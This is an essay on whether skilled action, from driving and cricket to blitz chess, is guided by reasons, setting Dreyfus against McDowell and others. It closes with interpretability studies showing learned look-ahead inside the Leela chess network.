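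Fridland also argues that intellectualists can't explain how people apply the right knowledge at the right moment. Intellectualists say this happens automatically, but also that only knowledge makes an action intelligent. An unintelligent mechanism would then have to select exactly the knowledge each new situation requires, which is Ryle's chess problem again. Intellectualists could avoid this problem by admitting that some automatic processes are intelligent in their own right. They would have to give up the claim that all intelligence in action comes from knowing facts, but they could still say that knowledge guides much of what people do intelligently.

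### How little a belief can be

Whether experts act on knowledge also depends on what counts as knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer argue that people can know things they can't put into words. A boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handers can still throw some punches and say, "This is how you do it." Stanley and Krakauer also borrow Wittgenstein's example of knowing how a clarinet sounds without being able to say it.

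The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for intellectualists. Ball players about to make a catch move their eyes ahead of the ball one or more times, but they believe that they watch it all the way. They seem to know how to catch without believing that they do it this way. Intellectualists can reply with a less demanding account of belief, on which believing something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. By this standard, the players do believe that moving their eyes ahead is a way to catch the ball, because they reliably do it when they want to catch one.

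This reply saves the theory, but if the right dispositions are enough for belief, then Dreyfus's expert has beliefs too, and Dreyfus could agree by changing only a word in his account. Propositional reasoning requires more, since a belief's content has to affect what the person goes on to think or do. The belief about diesel meets this condition because it might also lead the driver to warn a friend or take another exit. The ball player's supposed belief about eye movements only helps with catching. Calling them both beliefs hides the difference that the two sides were arguing about.

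Robertson and Hutto also deny that skilled action is always intentional. They describe someone with a knack for making other people feel insecure. He picks up on small things about each person and responds to them, perhaps while trying to put everyone at ease. They count this as a skill, though he doesn't intend the result. It fails Aristotle's test for a skill, because he can't choose to stop or to do it badly. The example still shows that behaviour can be finely adapted to a situation without serving anything the person is trying to do.

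Their own explanation is that experts combine flexible habits with an ability to respond to information in their surroundings without representing it. It fits the case of a fielder who can see the ball, but it doesn't fit the driver's, because nothing visible on the ramp carries the information about the diesel.

### Borg's defence of common-sense psychology

The philosopher Emma Borg (2024) argues in *Acting for Reasons* that people typically do what they do because of what they want and believe. Someone opens a jar, for example, because they would like a biscuit and think there is one inside. This view is broader than intellectualism and doesn't commit her to any theory of knowing how. Her opponents are mainly psychologists and economists, whose experiments seem to show that people mostly act from habit and intuition and ignore much of the evidence they have.

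Borg discusses the argument in an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, where she says that adults generally respond to reasons, though "not always, and not always properly". She argues first that ordinary psychology predicts behaviour remarkably well, and takes an example from Jerry Fodor. A stranger telephones to ask whether you will give a lecture, and you say you will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday. Because of that short call, two people who have never met turn up at the same airport at the same time. If one of them isn't there, the cause is more likely to be the airline or the traffic than a mistaken prediction. She also argues that it is hard to see how we could praise or blame people who didn't respond to reasons.

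The experiments concern *heuristics*, the shortcuts that people use to reach decisions. Borg says that people who rely on a heuristic are not acting for reasons if it is a habit that takes no account of reasons, but that they are still consulting evidence if it is a rule of thumb for deciding on limited evidence. According to theories of *bounded rationality*, a good-enough judgement based on some of the evidence can be rational, given how little time and information people usually have.

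Two visitors to an unfamiliar town choose the busier of two restaurants. They haven't read the menus or any reviews, but a full room is some evidence of good food. They then learn that the room is full because a tour company booked it for a coach party. If one of them reconsidered, that would show that the crowd had been serving as evidence. If the other still went in, the crowd may just have attracted that person.

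Borg's point needs a test of whether people would drop a cue on learning that it was misleading. Without that test, it would also imply that Brooks's robot Allen had reasons, because Allen responded to limited information about its surroundings when it turned away from a sonar echo. Few people would say that it had reasons. An experiment that shows only that people used a single cue therefore doesn't decide between Borg and her opponents.

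### Two systems, or one mind

Someone could accept all this about decisions and still object that common-sense psychology is true only of carefully considered actions, which are a tiny part of human behaviour. Borg (2026) took up this objection in *Twitches, Fidgets, Habits, Skills*, a talk at York. She argued that it assumes two encapsulated systems, one for thought and one for action, and that we have reason to resist this assumption. A system is *encapsulated* if information held elsewhere in the mind can't affect how it works. The usual example is a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found them to be the same length.

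If the driver's skill were encapsulated in this way, the radio report could not have changed it, and the driver would have had to slow down early by deliberate effort. Real skills don't seem to be encapsulated. A pianist told that one key is sticking will play differently, and so will a tennis player who hears that her opponent has a bad knee. Dreyfus doesn't have to believe in encapsulated systems. He can say that the news changes how things look to the player, but he would still have to explain how.

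Psychologists have their own reasons to doubt that the mind divides neatly in two. On a popular view, there are two kinds of mental process: one is unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and the other is intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that well-established findings suggest they don't. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear with little effort and hardly notices, but does it intentionally and can stop.

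Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and others who defend the distinction between two kinds of process reply that their theory never required all these features to occur together. They define the effortful kind by its use of *working memory*, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The theory may well be defensible in this form, but it no longer supports the objection to Borg, because a process that makes little use of working memory could still depend on what the person believes.

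### Sentence-like representations in automatic processes

If beliefs can affect fast and automatic processes, those processes must be able to use the content of those beliefs. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that they can in *The best game in town* (2023), which revives the language-of-thought hypothesis. On this hypothesis, much thinking uses inner representations built from parts, as sentences are built from words. The parts keep their meaning when they change places, so the mind can represent both that the dog chased the cat and that the cat chased the dog. Such representations can also include something like "not" and "or", be about abstract categories, and be used in many different inferences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind also uses other kinds of representation, including image-like ones.

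Some of the evidence comes from perception. When people watch several objects move about, they seem to keep a temporary record of each one, which psychologists call an *object file*. Suppose the word "apple" appears briefly in one of two boxes and the boxes then move. People recognise a picture of an apple faster if it appears in the box that had held the word. The word and the picture look nothing alike, so the record must include what kind of thing was in the box, not just how it looked.

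People also make quick evaluations without meaning to, and these can change when they learn a new fact. In experiments by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson, people read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, and they formed a bad impression of him that showed up even on tests designed to catch automatic reactions. When they then learned that he had broken in to rescue children from a fire, their automatic reactions improved. A simple association between the man and burglary should not have changed so easily. The new fact changed what the earlier ones meant, which is how beliefs affect each other.

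The evidence from animals is more open to dispute. An animal that knows there is food in one of two cups, and sees that one is empty, will often choose the other. It may have reasoned "this one or that one; not this one; so that one", or it may just avoid empty cups. Researchers therefore use four cups in two pairs, with food in one cup of each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, only its partner is certain to contain food, so an animal that just avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer the partner to the other two. Baboons have shown this preference. In a commentary on the baboon study, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argued that there is still no good evidence that animals or very young children use a symbol for "or" to make this inference. An animal might instead guess where the food is in each pair, change its guess when it sees the empty cup, and feel surer of the new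 guess than of its guess about the other pair.

Carey's objection matters a good deal for deciding which creatures reason with propositions, but less for adult humans, who can certainly think "this one or that one". Her point about baboons doesn't explain why people's automatic reactions to a burglar became more favourable when they learned about the fire.

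## Acting for reasons without deliberating

People's changed reactions to the burglar suggest that a response can be automatic and still depend on what someone knows. John McDowell made a similar but more general claim in his 2007 reply to Dreyfus. He accepted that practised people usually act without deliberating, but he denied that this puts their actions outside reason.

### McDowell's reply to Dreyfus

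McDowell's reply depends on what he means by a conceptual capacity. *Agent and Person*, a chapter on the debate, explains this with his example of danger. A dog that runs from danger is responding to a reason for running. A person can do the same, but can also stop and ask whether the danger is serious enough to run from. For McDowell, conceptual capacities belong to this ability to treat a reason as a reason. He thinks that people need language to have these capacities, but that words don't have to pass through their minds whenever they act. He says they don't have to stop and question their reasons either, because "it is enough that one could."

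McDowell therefore distinguishes exercising conceptual capacities from their being *operative*. Someone exercises them when she weighs the evidence and concludes that it has rained. If she just glances out of the window and sees that the street is wet, she hasn't chosen which concepts to apply, but she could go on to state, doubt or reason from what she sees. McDowell says that her conceptual capacities are operative in what she sees, and he thinks that they are operative in unreflective action too.

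Ward (2025), in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares himself with a dog called Nelly when each leaps to catch a frisbee. Neither stops to think, but only Ward could ask whether leaping was a good idea. On McDowell's view, this makes their abilities to catch a frisbee different in kind. Ward borrows two terms from Matthew Boyle to describe the disagreement between McDowell and Dreyfus. An *additive* view holds that reason is added to the abilities people share with animals without changing them, while a *transformative* view holds that reason changes those abilities throughout. Dreyfus's view is additive, since he pictures coping as a ground floor with concepts upstairs, and McDowell's is transformative.

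Ward's main argument for McDowell concerns justification. A doughnut on Ward's desk gives him a reason to believe that it is there and, if he is hungry, a reason to eat it. McDowell can explain this easily, because he holds that what Ward sees is also something Ward can judge to be so. Dreyfus thinks that absorbed perception has no conceptual content, so he has to explain how it becomes something that can support a judgement. Dreyfus admits this problem, and Ward doubts that he can solve it.

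But one thing can support another without having the same form. A photograph isn't a statement, yet it can give someone good reason to believe that there was a doughnut on the desk. McDowell could reply that the photograph helps only someone who can see what it shows, which raises his question about seeing again. But Ward notes that McDowell himself later suggested that perceptual content may not be propositional, though it is still suitable for use in judgements.

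### Whether an unused capacity can be at work

Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, calls the idea of an operative capacity a category mistake. People sometimes exercise their capacity to reflect, but it doesn't follow that this capacity is at work the rest of the time. Similarly, someone who speaks Portuguese isn't using that ability while she chops onions. Dreyfus also complains that McDowell never describes what it is like for absorbed action to be full of concepts, which leaves the claim unclear.

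Dreyfus's own description leaves out the subject. A chess grandmaster told him that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position. When people leave a room, their hand takes the shape of the doorknob although they don't see it as a doorknob. Dreyfus distinguishes between an affordance and a *solicitation*. A door affords leaving whether or not anyone wants to leave, whereas a solicitation is the pull of the doorknob on the hand of someone who is leaving. An affordance and a desire together can give a person a reason to act, but in Dreyfus's view, someone who responds to a solicitation doesn't need a reason.

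Ward answers the complaint about meaning by comparing experience to food. Something is food if it can be eaten, and likewise an experience has conceptual structure if the person could reflect on it, whether or not she does. This makes the claim clear but very modest. A capacity to reflect that a person never uses doesn't obviously help to explain what she did.

A stronger reading is available, though neither Dreyfus nor McDowell puts it this way. Suppose a third baseman picks up a ball near the line and is about to throw to first base, but holds on to it when the umpire calls it foul. Dreyfus says that an absorbed expert needs only a brain that compares the present performance with past ones and signals when something is going wrong. But the fielder stopped because he no longer had any reason to throw, not because the throw was going wrong. If his throwing responds to this kind of information,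 his grasp of reasons guides it even when he doesn't reflect. Dreyfus could reply that the umpire's call removed the solicitation to throw. But then what solicits a throw depends on what the fielder understands about the rules, which is close to McDowell's view.

Their main example was another baseball player, Chuck Knoblauch, who began to have trouble with his throws. Dreyfus blamed this on Knoblauch's thinking about how he threw. He argued that if thinking had merely made explicit a content that was already there, it wouldn't have ruined the throw, so it must have introduced a different kind of content. McDowell replied that the content could be the same and only its use different, since letting what one sees guide a throw is different from examining what one sees. He also suggested that Knoblauch was trying to perform the small movements within the throw as if each were a separate action.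 Dreyfus found this convincing, but still held that even noticing that things are going well is enough to make an expert perform worse. The philosopher Barbara Montero points out that Knoblauch himself never said that thinking was the cause, so Dreyfus and McDowell may have been explaining something that didn't happen.

A reviewer of a 2013 collection on the debate, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sees a gap in McDowell's case. McDowell says that when Knoblauch played well, he knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. The reviewer calls such facts banal because they don't explain why he threw at that moment and in that way. If Dreyfus is right, a sensitivity that Knoblauch could not have put into a thought guided these details, and any detailed explanation he gave later would be a reconstruction. Taylor Carman, another contributor to the collection, makes a similar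 point about conversation. People respond to its tempo and mood, and to whose turn it is, in ways they would struggle to describe.

This objection works against the claim that concepts shape every part of what people do, but it does not show that Knoblauch had no reason for throwing to first base. Dreyfus nearly grants that Knoblauch had one. He allows that an "I" always plans and starts an action such as going for a walk, and denies only that people experience an "I" in the walking itself. He also accepts that his coping is his own and that he is responsible for it, because he can stop it. He admits misreading McDowell, first as saying that concepts must be general and then as saying that the mind works best when it is detached from action.

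McDowell conceded less, though he agreed that perception can give people reasons only because they also have the kind of practical skills that other animals have. The remaining dispute is mostly about how far reasons extend to the details of an action.

McDowell also has trouble accounting for infants. Zahavi observes that McDowell and Dreyfus both tie the mind to concepts and disagree mainly about whether the mind is present in absorbed coping. On McDowell's view, infants acquire a mind when other people bring them into a language. Zahavi asks how infants could learn a language without already having a mind. Ward accepts that defenders of the transformative view still need to explain how reason changes the abilities people start with.

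### Reasons that hold in only one setting

Susan Hurley argued in 2003 that an animal can have reasons of its own without concepts. She thought animals could occupy islands of practical rationality, on which they act for reasons they can't carry over to other situations. She required that an animal's behaviour depend on how its goals and information combine, rather than being a fixed response to each stimulus, and that the animal be able to make mistakes. She did not require it to be able to use the same information for any purpose, as people with concepts roughly can.

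One of her examples came from Sarah Boysen's work with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets and received the other dish. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount and so got the smaller one. They had also learned some numerals, and when Boysen used these in place of the sweets, they pointed to the smaller number and got more. They could act on the fact that pointing to less brings more, but only when they couldn't see the food.

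For Hurley, a disposition can be tied to one context and still amount to having a reason, rather than mere training, provided that it is flexible enough within that context. A market trader, for example, may work out change instantly at the stall but fail the same sums on paper. We wouldn't conclude from this that she has no reason for the coins she hands over, since she gives a different amount when the price changes and can get it wrong. Her failure on paper shows how narrowly she can use what she knows.

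It is hard to say how flexible behaviour must be to count as acting for a reason. A chimpanzee that had only ever seen a two and a five might have learned to point to the two. If it also chose correctly between a three and a four the first time it saw them together, this explanation would fail, but the chimpanzee might still be following a simple rule about numerals. Hurley's conditions can be met to different degrees, so they may not give a sharp line between having a reason and merely responding. McDowell's condition gives a sharper one, because a creature either can or can't ask whether its reason is good enough. But his condition would mean that no animal without language ever responds to a reason as a reason.

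In *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010), Erik Rietveld tries to keep what is right in both McDowell and Dreyfus. He argues that they agree on more than their exchange suggests, including the importance of embodied skill and of responding to the affordances relevant in a particular situation. He himself holds that unreflective action already involves a sense of better and worse. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, an architect looks at a door, is dissatisfied because it is too low, and has it made higher. The dissatisfaction is directed at this door and leads straight to changing it, without the architect needing to consult a rule about doors.

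This resembles the tension that Dreyfus's tennis player feels when a stroke isn't right, but Rietveld gives other people a larger role. He and Julian Kiverstein hold that affordances depend on the abilities available in a whole way of life, and that people acquire these abilities by learning shared ways of doing things. Architects learn from other architects what a good door looks like. An architect's dissatisfaction can therefore be mistaken, because the door may be good by a standard outside the architect's own feelings. This meets Hurley's condition about mistakes without requiring the architect to put any reason into words.

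### What the footballer's reason is

This leaves open what a reason is. Davidson's followers say that the reason for which someone acts is a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire. Starzak and Schlicht prefer the view of Maria Alvarez and others that reasons are facts. On this view, a single fact, such as that the ramp is wet, can both favour an action and be the agent's reason for it. If the reasons that justify actions were facts and the reasons that motivate people were mental states, nobody could act for the reason that justified their action. Moreover, the driver takes into account the fact that the ramp is wet, not their own belief that it is.

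People also act on things that aren't facts. Suppose a crew cleaned the diesel off the exit ramp at noon and the driver, not knowing this, still slowed early. There was no diesel, so the diesel can't have been the reason. Alvarez says that such people act for an apparent reason, and that we explain their actions by what they believed. This is consistent, but it implies that two drivers with the same beliefs, on ramps that look the same, slow down for different kinds of reason if a crew has cleaned only one of the ramps. Whichever view we take, a person can't act on a fact without being suitably related to it.

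Philosophers who think that reasons are facts usually say that a person must explicitly endorse the reasons they act for. Caroline Arruda and Daniel Povinelli describe the standard view as requiring people to be aware of the reason as their own and to understand that it favours the action. The reason must also come from their deliberation or be able to play a part in it. The footballer who dribbles left around a defender doesn't meet these conditions, but she is surely acting for reasons. Arruda and Povinelli therefore propose a second, *directed* relationship to reasons. The attitudes behind her choice have to be hers, and they may include habits from years of drills. She could give reasons for what she did, although she doesn't, and she wouldn't be surprised that she held them if someone spelled them out.

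Arruda and Povinelli still treat the footballer's reasons as beliefs and desires. Starzak and Schlicht keep the directed relationship but suggest that her reason could be the affordance itself, here the chance to get past on the left. They suggest this because they count affordances as facts.

An affordance seldom explains an action completely. The footballer could also have passed or perhaps shot, so the gap on the left can't by itself explain why she dribbled into it. Rietveld and Kiverstein say that affordances become solicitations when they are relevant to a person's concerns. A glass of water on the desk, for instance, attracts someone only when she is thirsty. Starzak and Schlicht object that this makes the agent too passive, and that nobody has yet explained convincingly how solicitations lead people to act. They find explanations by affordances most convincing for very simple creatures,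 which have hardly any alternatives.

An affordance can also justify an action, by whatever standard we choose. Starzak and Schlicht notice that if the standard is survival and reproduction, simpler creatures are, oddly, more reliable at doing what they have reason to do, because natural selection has left them so few other options.

Following Fred Dretske, Starzak and Schlicht suggest that whether an affordance is an agent's own reason depends on whether the agent learned to respond to it. An animal that repeats what turned out well and gives up what turned out badly is guided by its own evaluation of the results. On this view, many animals would act for reasons of their own, but creatures whose behaviour is fixed at birth would not.

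Learning by itself seems too easy a condition for having reasons of one's own. The three-neuron agents that Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved could learn, but few people would say that they had such reasons. Starzak and Schlicht ask whether every kind of learning is enough, and these agents suggest that it isn't. Arruda and Povinelli's requirement that an agent be able to give explicit reasons, however, would exclude every animal that can't speak. Hurley's conditions fall between these two, which makes them a natural addition to Starzak and Schlicht's account.

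### Thought and habit in the same movement

The footballer may still be thinking as she plays, even if she doesn't deliberate about which way to go. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed in 2016 that skilled people use *meshed control*, in which thought and automatic processes work together during the action. On this account, automatic processes take over most of the details of movement with practice, which frees experts to think about the situation as a whole and what to aim at instead. A driver on a wet ramp might be thinking "take this one gently" while well-practised processes adjust the foot.

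*Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a cricketer who has less than half a second to play a shot at a ball travelling at 140 kilometres an hour, and who sends it through a narrow gap between the fielders. The stroke is thoroughly practised, but he also draws on his experience of this bowler in these conditions and on the state of the match. The shot is as fast as a reflex, but a reflex would not take the score into account. Sutton and colleagues don't think that the cricketer deliberates or sends instructions to his body. They propose a kind of thinking between deliberation and mindless response, which they believe Dreyfus overlooked.

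The cricketer is an illustration rather than an experiment, but some evidence supports the same conclusion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites research in which the most experienced pilots did more analysis than less experienced ones, which helped them understand problems and respond quickly. On Dreyfus's account, we would expect the opposite, at least in ordinary flight. Montero, a former ballet dancer, describes deliberating on stage about how to respond to the music, and says dancers may whisper instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to stay focused. She thinks performances on autopilot lack spark.

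Dreyfus could accept the evidence about pilots, since he allows that experts think when something goes wrong. The dancers are harder for him to explain, because they think while the performance is going well. But the evidence about them consists of their own reports, which can't show whether the whispering improves the dancing or merely accompanies it.

Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Manuel Heras-Escribano (2021) agree that skilled people pay attention, but they deny that this involves representations. They object to the common assumption that an action must be either blindly automatic or the product of computations on representations. Their alternative combines Gibson's psychology with the American philosopher John Dewey's theory of habit. They describe a skilled performance as a sequence of habits, each linking perception and movement for a particular task. The habits fit together and make it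 easier to know where to look and what to do next. Conscious attention to affordances keeps the habits from becoming rote. For example, a cook chopping carrots by habit may feel the knife drag on a woody one and press harder.

This account shares Dreyfus's view of representation but not his view of attention. He thinks experts do worse when they attend to what they are doing or to the things that solicit them. The account works well for the cook, because she can get the information she needs from the carrot when she needs it.

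Experience can also train a batsman to watch a particular bowler's hand for a slow ball, and Segundo-Ortin and Heras-Escribano can count this as a habit. They have more trouble explaining a batsman who has never faced the bowler but watches for the slow ball because a teammate mentioned it in the dressing room. The batsman can't get this information from anything in view, as with the driver's news about the diesel.

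## Whether speed leaves room for thought

A batsman facing a fast bowler has less than half a second to play his shot. Dreyfus and many others take such speed as evidence that skilled action doesn't depend on reasoning. They argue that the response comes too soon after the event for any reasoning to happen in between.

This conclusion depends on the false and rarely stated premise that reasoning can guide a response only if it happens between the event and the response. Suppose a goalkeeper has studied a penalty taker and decides, while walking to the goal line, to dive left if the run-up is short. The run-up is short, and he dives left at once. His reasoning a minute earlier determined which way he dived.

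The premise that fast action leaves no time for thought is also open to doubt. Conscious deliberation often takes seconds, so some actions are too fast to involve it. But most defenders of common-sense psychology say that beliefs guide fast action without deliberation, and it is much harder to say how long that would take.

### Half a second to play a shot

The bowler releases the ball about 18 metres from the batsman. At 140 kilometres an hour it travels nearly 39 metres a second, so it would arrive in about 0.46 seconds if it didn't slow down. In 1987 the psychologist Peter McLeod tested how late a batsman can still change his shot by having professional cricketers bat on a pitch that made the ball move unpredictably when it bounced. They needed about a fifth of a second to adjust, no faster than ordinary people in laboratory tests of reaction time. A fast ball covers nearly eight metres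 in that time, so whatever it does over the last eight metres comes too late to affect the shot. That leaves the batsman only about a quarter of a second to see what he needs.

In a 2000 study, Michael Land and McLeod recorded the eye movements of three batsmen of different standards as they faced a bowling machine. The batsmen watched the ball leave the machine, then moved their eyes ahead to where they expected it to bounce, and followed it for a tenth to a fifth of a second after the bounce. The better batsmen moved their eyes to the expected bounce point sooner.

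A batsman's eyes move to the place where the ball is likely to bounce before it gets there. Some inner state must direct them, and that state is wrong if the ball bounces somewhere else, so it meets the definition of a representation. It need not be a belief, because long practice could have linked the look of a ball leaving the hand to a place on the pitch, or the brain might use a forward model, which predicts what will happen next.

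Sutton and colleagues discuss the same difference between elite players and novices. They note that because the experts look away from the ball earlier, the coaching maxim "watch the ball" seems to be only a beginner's aid. Yet the most experienced elite cricketer they interviewed said that he tells himself to watch the ball and play straight before every delivery, just as the bowler reaches his final stride. They think the words help to reset a practised routine rather than instruct his body, and that their meaning may hardly matter any more. If so, the cricketer shows that words can help a fast action, but not that a proposition guides it, because a nonsense word might work as well.

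### Fast reflexes and prior instructions

Experiments on reflexes give better evidence that what a person has understood can shape a very fast response. A muscle that is suddenly stretched responds in stages. The first burst of activity begins after about twenty milliseconds and hardly depends on what the person intends. A second begins after about fifty milliseconds. In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond told people either to resist or to let go, then pulled suddenly on their forearms. By the second stage, the muscle was responding more strongly in the people who were trying to resist.

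Andrew Pruszynski, Isaac Kurtzer and Stephen Scott obtained a similar result in 2008 by changing the goal instead of the instruction. People had to put a hand in a target after a motor pushed their arm. The same push carried the hand towards the target in some trials and away from it in others. The muscle's response in the first fifty milliseconds was much the same in both cases, but over the next fifty it was stronger when the push carried the hand away from the target.

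Nobody can feel a push, think about it and decide what to do within a tenth of a second. The participants in these experiments had decided beforehand how to respond, and that decision changed a response that began before they could have made a new decision. The experiments are therefore direct counterexamples to the hidden premise that thought cannot shape a response that begins too soon for deliberation.

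Dreyfus could say that the instruction set up a disposition, and that the push then triggered it. This is probably true, but his opponents can agree. Someone who intends to resist acquires a disposition to resist, and the intention explains why they have it now. How quickly the disposition can change also matters, since practice builds dispositions slowly, while in Hammond's experiment one sentence was enough to reverse the response. But "resist" and "let go" are very simple instructions, and one could perhaps train a dog to do the same with two tones. So the experiments don't show that complicated reasoning could affect a movement this fast.

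### Chess at a few seconds a move

Chess players have more time than batsmen, and their play is closer to what people ordinarily call thinking. The strong players in Dreyfus's argument from speed take five to ten seconds a move. In 1986, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own.

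The sums must have taken up much of the attention Kaplan would have needed to work through variations. But he was only one player, and the brothers didn't measure how much better he would have played without the sums. The demonstration also doesn't rule out that his beliefs about the position influenced his moves, since people can use a belief without attending to it.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied games that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, but his results implied a rating only slightly below his usual one. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognising familiar patterns contributes more to such play than looking ahead does.

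In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in hundreds of slow and rapid games. The same players made more and bigger blunders in rapid chess. Gobet (2003) replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that these results fit a theory in which recognition and search work together. On this theory, a familiar pattern suggests a few promising moves, and the player looks ahead only from those. If that is right, the extra blunders show that search matters, but not that it matters more than recognition.

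Bruce Burns used *blitz* chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. In a game of forty moves, that is seven and a half seconds a move, in the middle of Dreyfus's range. Burns found in 2004 that players' results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in their ordinary ratings, although they had less than a twentieth of the usual time. So whatever makes one player better than another mostly still works at this speed. But this doesn't show that people play nearly as well in blitz, because they could all play worse and still rank in almost the same order.

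In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked players to think aloud about tactical problems, then used a program to score both the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. Experts and weaker players both improved on their first idea, on easy problems as well as hard ones. The experts' improvement on easy problems is surprising on Dreyfus's account, because an expert should simply see what to do.

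Together these studies suggest that fast recognition accounts for much of chess skill and that further thought makes even experts better. Dreyfus can accept this, since he never said that grandmasters gain nothing by thinking. However, the studies don't show what kind of process fast recognition is. Dreyfus counts whatever a player does in five seconds as intuition, but a player who sees at a glance that the king's side is weak may attack there because of what that weakness means for the rest of the game.

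### Whether thinking spoils the action

If thought had no part in fast skilled action, we might expect thinking during the action to disrupt it. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues reported evidence of such disruption in 2002. They had experienced golfers putt while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their swing and saying "stop" when it finished. The golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing, even though both conditions gave them a second task. In a second experiment, people dribbled a football around cones. Reporting which side of the foot had just touched the ball made experienced players worse when they used their better foot, but it helped novices.

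This would explain why people sometimes *choke*, or perform much worse than usual because a lot depends on the result. Pressure makes them attend to movements that normally need no attention. Beilock and Carr found in 2001 that people who learned to putt in front of a video camera, which made them self-conscious, coped better with pressure later. But choking doesn't always have this cause. In 2005 they found that pressure made some people worse at difficult mental arithmetic, apparently because worry took up working memory and left them too little to think through the sums.

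Barbara Montero thinks philosophers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the experiments on golf and football. The experimenters asked footballers to notice which side of their foot last touched the ball, which good players don't usually do. A good player might think about where the defender is or how fast to go, but nobody asked the players to think about that. They may have done worse because the unfamiliar task distracted them from useful thoughts. Little was at stake, so they also may not have been trying as hard as they would in a match.

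Montero's objection is a good one. The experiments show that attending to one small part of a well-practised movement can disrupt it. To support Dreyfus, they would have to show that thinking about what to aim at or how to respond to an opponent can also disrupt performance. The results fit meshed control equally well, because it also leaves the details of movement to automatic processes.

### What one pass through a network can contain

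Researchers can look inside a chess program to see how it chooses moves quickly. Most strong programs search, trying out many sequences of moves and replies before choosing a move. Some neural networks can also choose a move without searching. The network takes in the position, processes it in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and outputs a preference for certain moves. From the outside, this looks like nothing more than a trained response.

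In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed how strong such a network can be. They took positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network to predict these estimates. It reached a blitz rating of 2895, grandmaster level, against people on the website Lichess. It can't have memorised the answers, because almost every new game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

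This network did, however, compare alternatives, which Dreyfus says experts don't do. It scored each legal move separately, about thirty in a typical position, and chose the one with the highest score. It never explored how the opponent might answer. Adding search helped other networks a lot. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the network from the engine Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 when it guided a search.

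*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what Leela's network does when it chooses moves directly. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board and updates all of them at each of its fifteen layers. In one of the paper's puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook hasn't moved yet when the network chooses the knight move. If the network were just responding to how the position looks, there would be no special reason for h4 to matter much.

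The researchers made a small change to each board that altered the best move, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered version into the original. This had an unusually large effect when the square was that of the player's next move after the first, such as h4. At the tenth layer, the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13. Excluding the square they had altered and the one the first move went to, the most damaging other square would on average have reduced it only to about 37. The researchers also trained a small separate program to read the player's next move after the first from the numbers inside the network. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the network had random weights.

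So a single pass through Leela's network contains information about what will happen two moves later, counting each side's moves separately, and that information affects which move it chooses. The researchers picked difficult puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, so the result may not hold for ordinary positions. They also traced only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't work out fully how the network looks ahead.

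Cruz (2025) studied the same network further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found traces of moves up to the seventh, though they were faint by then. He also studied positions with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line, as we would expect if the network took account of where each line led. But disturbing the squares of the opponent's replies had no clear effect of its own, which is odd if the network works through a game as a person does. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

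In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network. For each of its two preferred moves, they identified the hundred internal features that most affected the move's probability. On average, only about 7 per cent of the features were shared by both moves, so the network seems to assess different moves largely in parallel. It also has blind spots. In one position White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29 per cent and slightly preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 92 per cent. A person working out the consequences of the queen move would find the checkmate with or without the pawn.

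A network may even look ahead successfully and then make a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not at the end. In these puzzles too, the network showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. But the last layers favoured safer moves, and the winning move was often a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

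Finding look-ahead inside the network doesn't show that the look-ahead determined this particular move. We also need to know what the network would have done without it. This resembles Davidson's problem about which of two reasons the driver acted on.

In 2002, Dreyfus offered feed-forward networks as a model of skill without representation. Leela's network is of this kind, yet it contains information about moves that nobody has made. This information can be wrong, and it helps determine what the network does. The network therefore represents something, even though it stores no library of past games.

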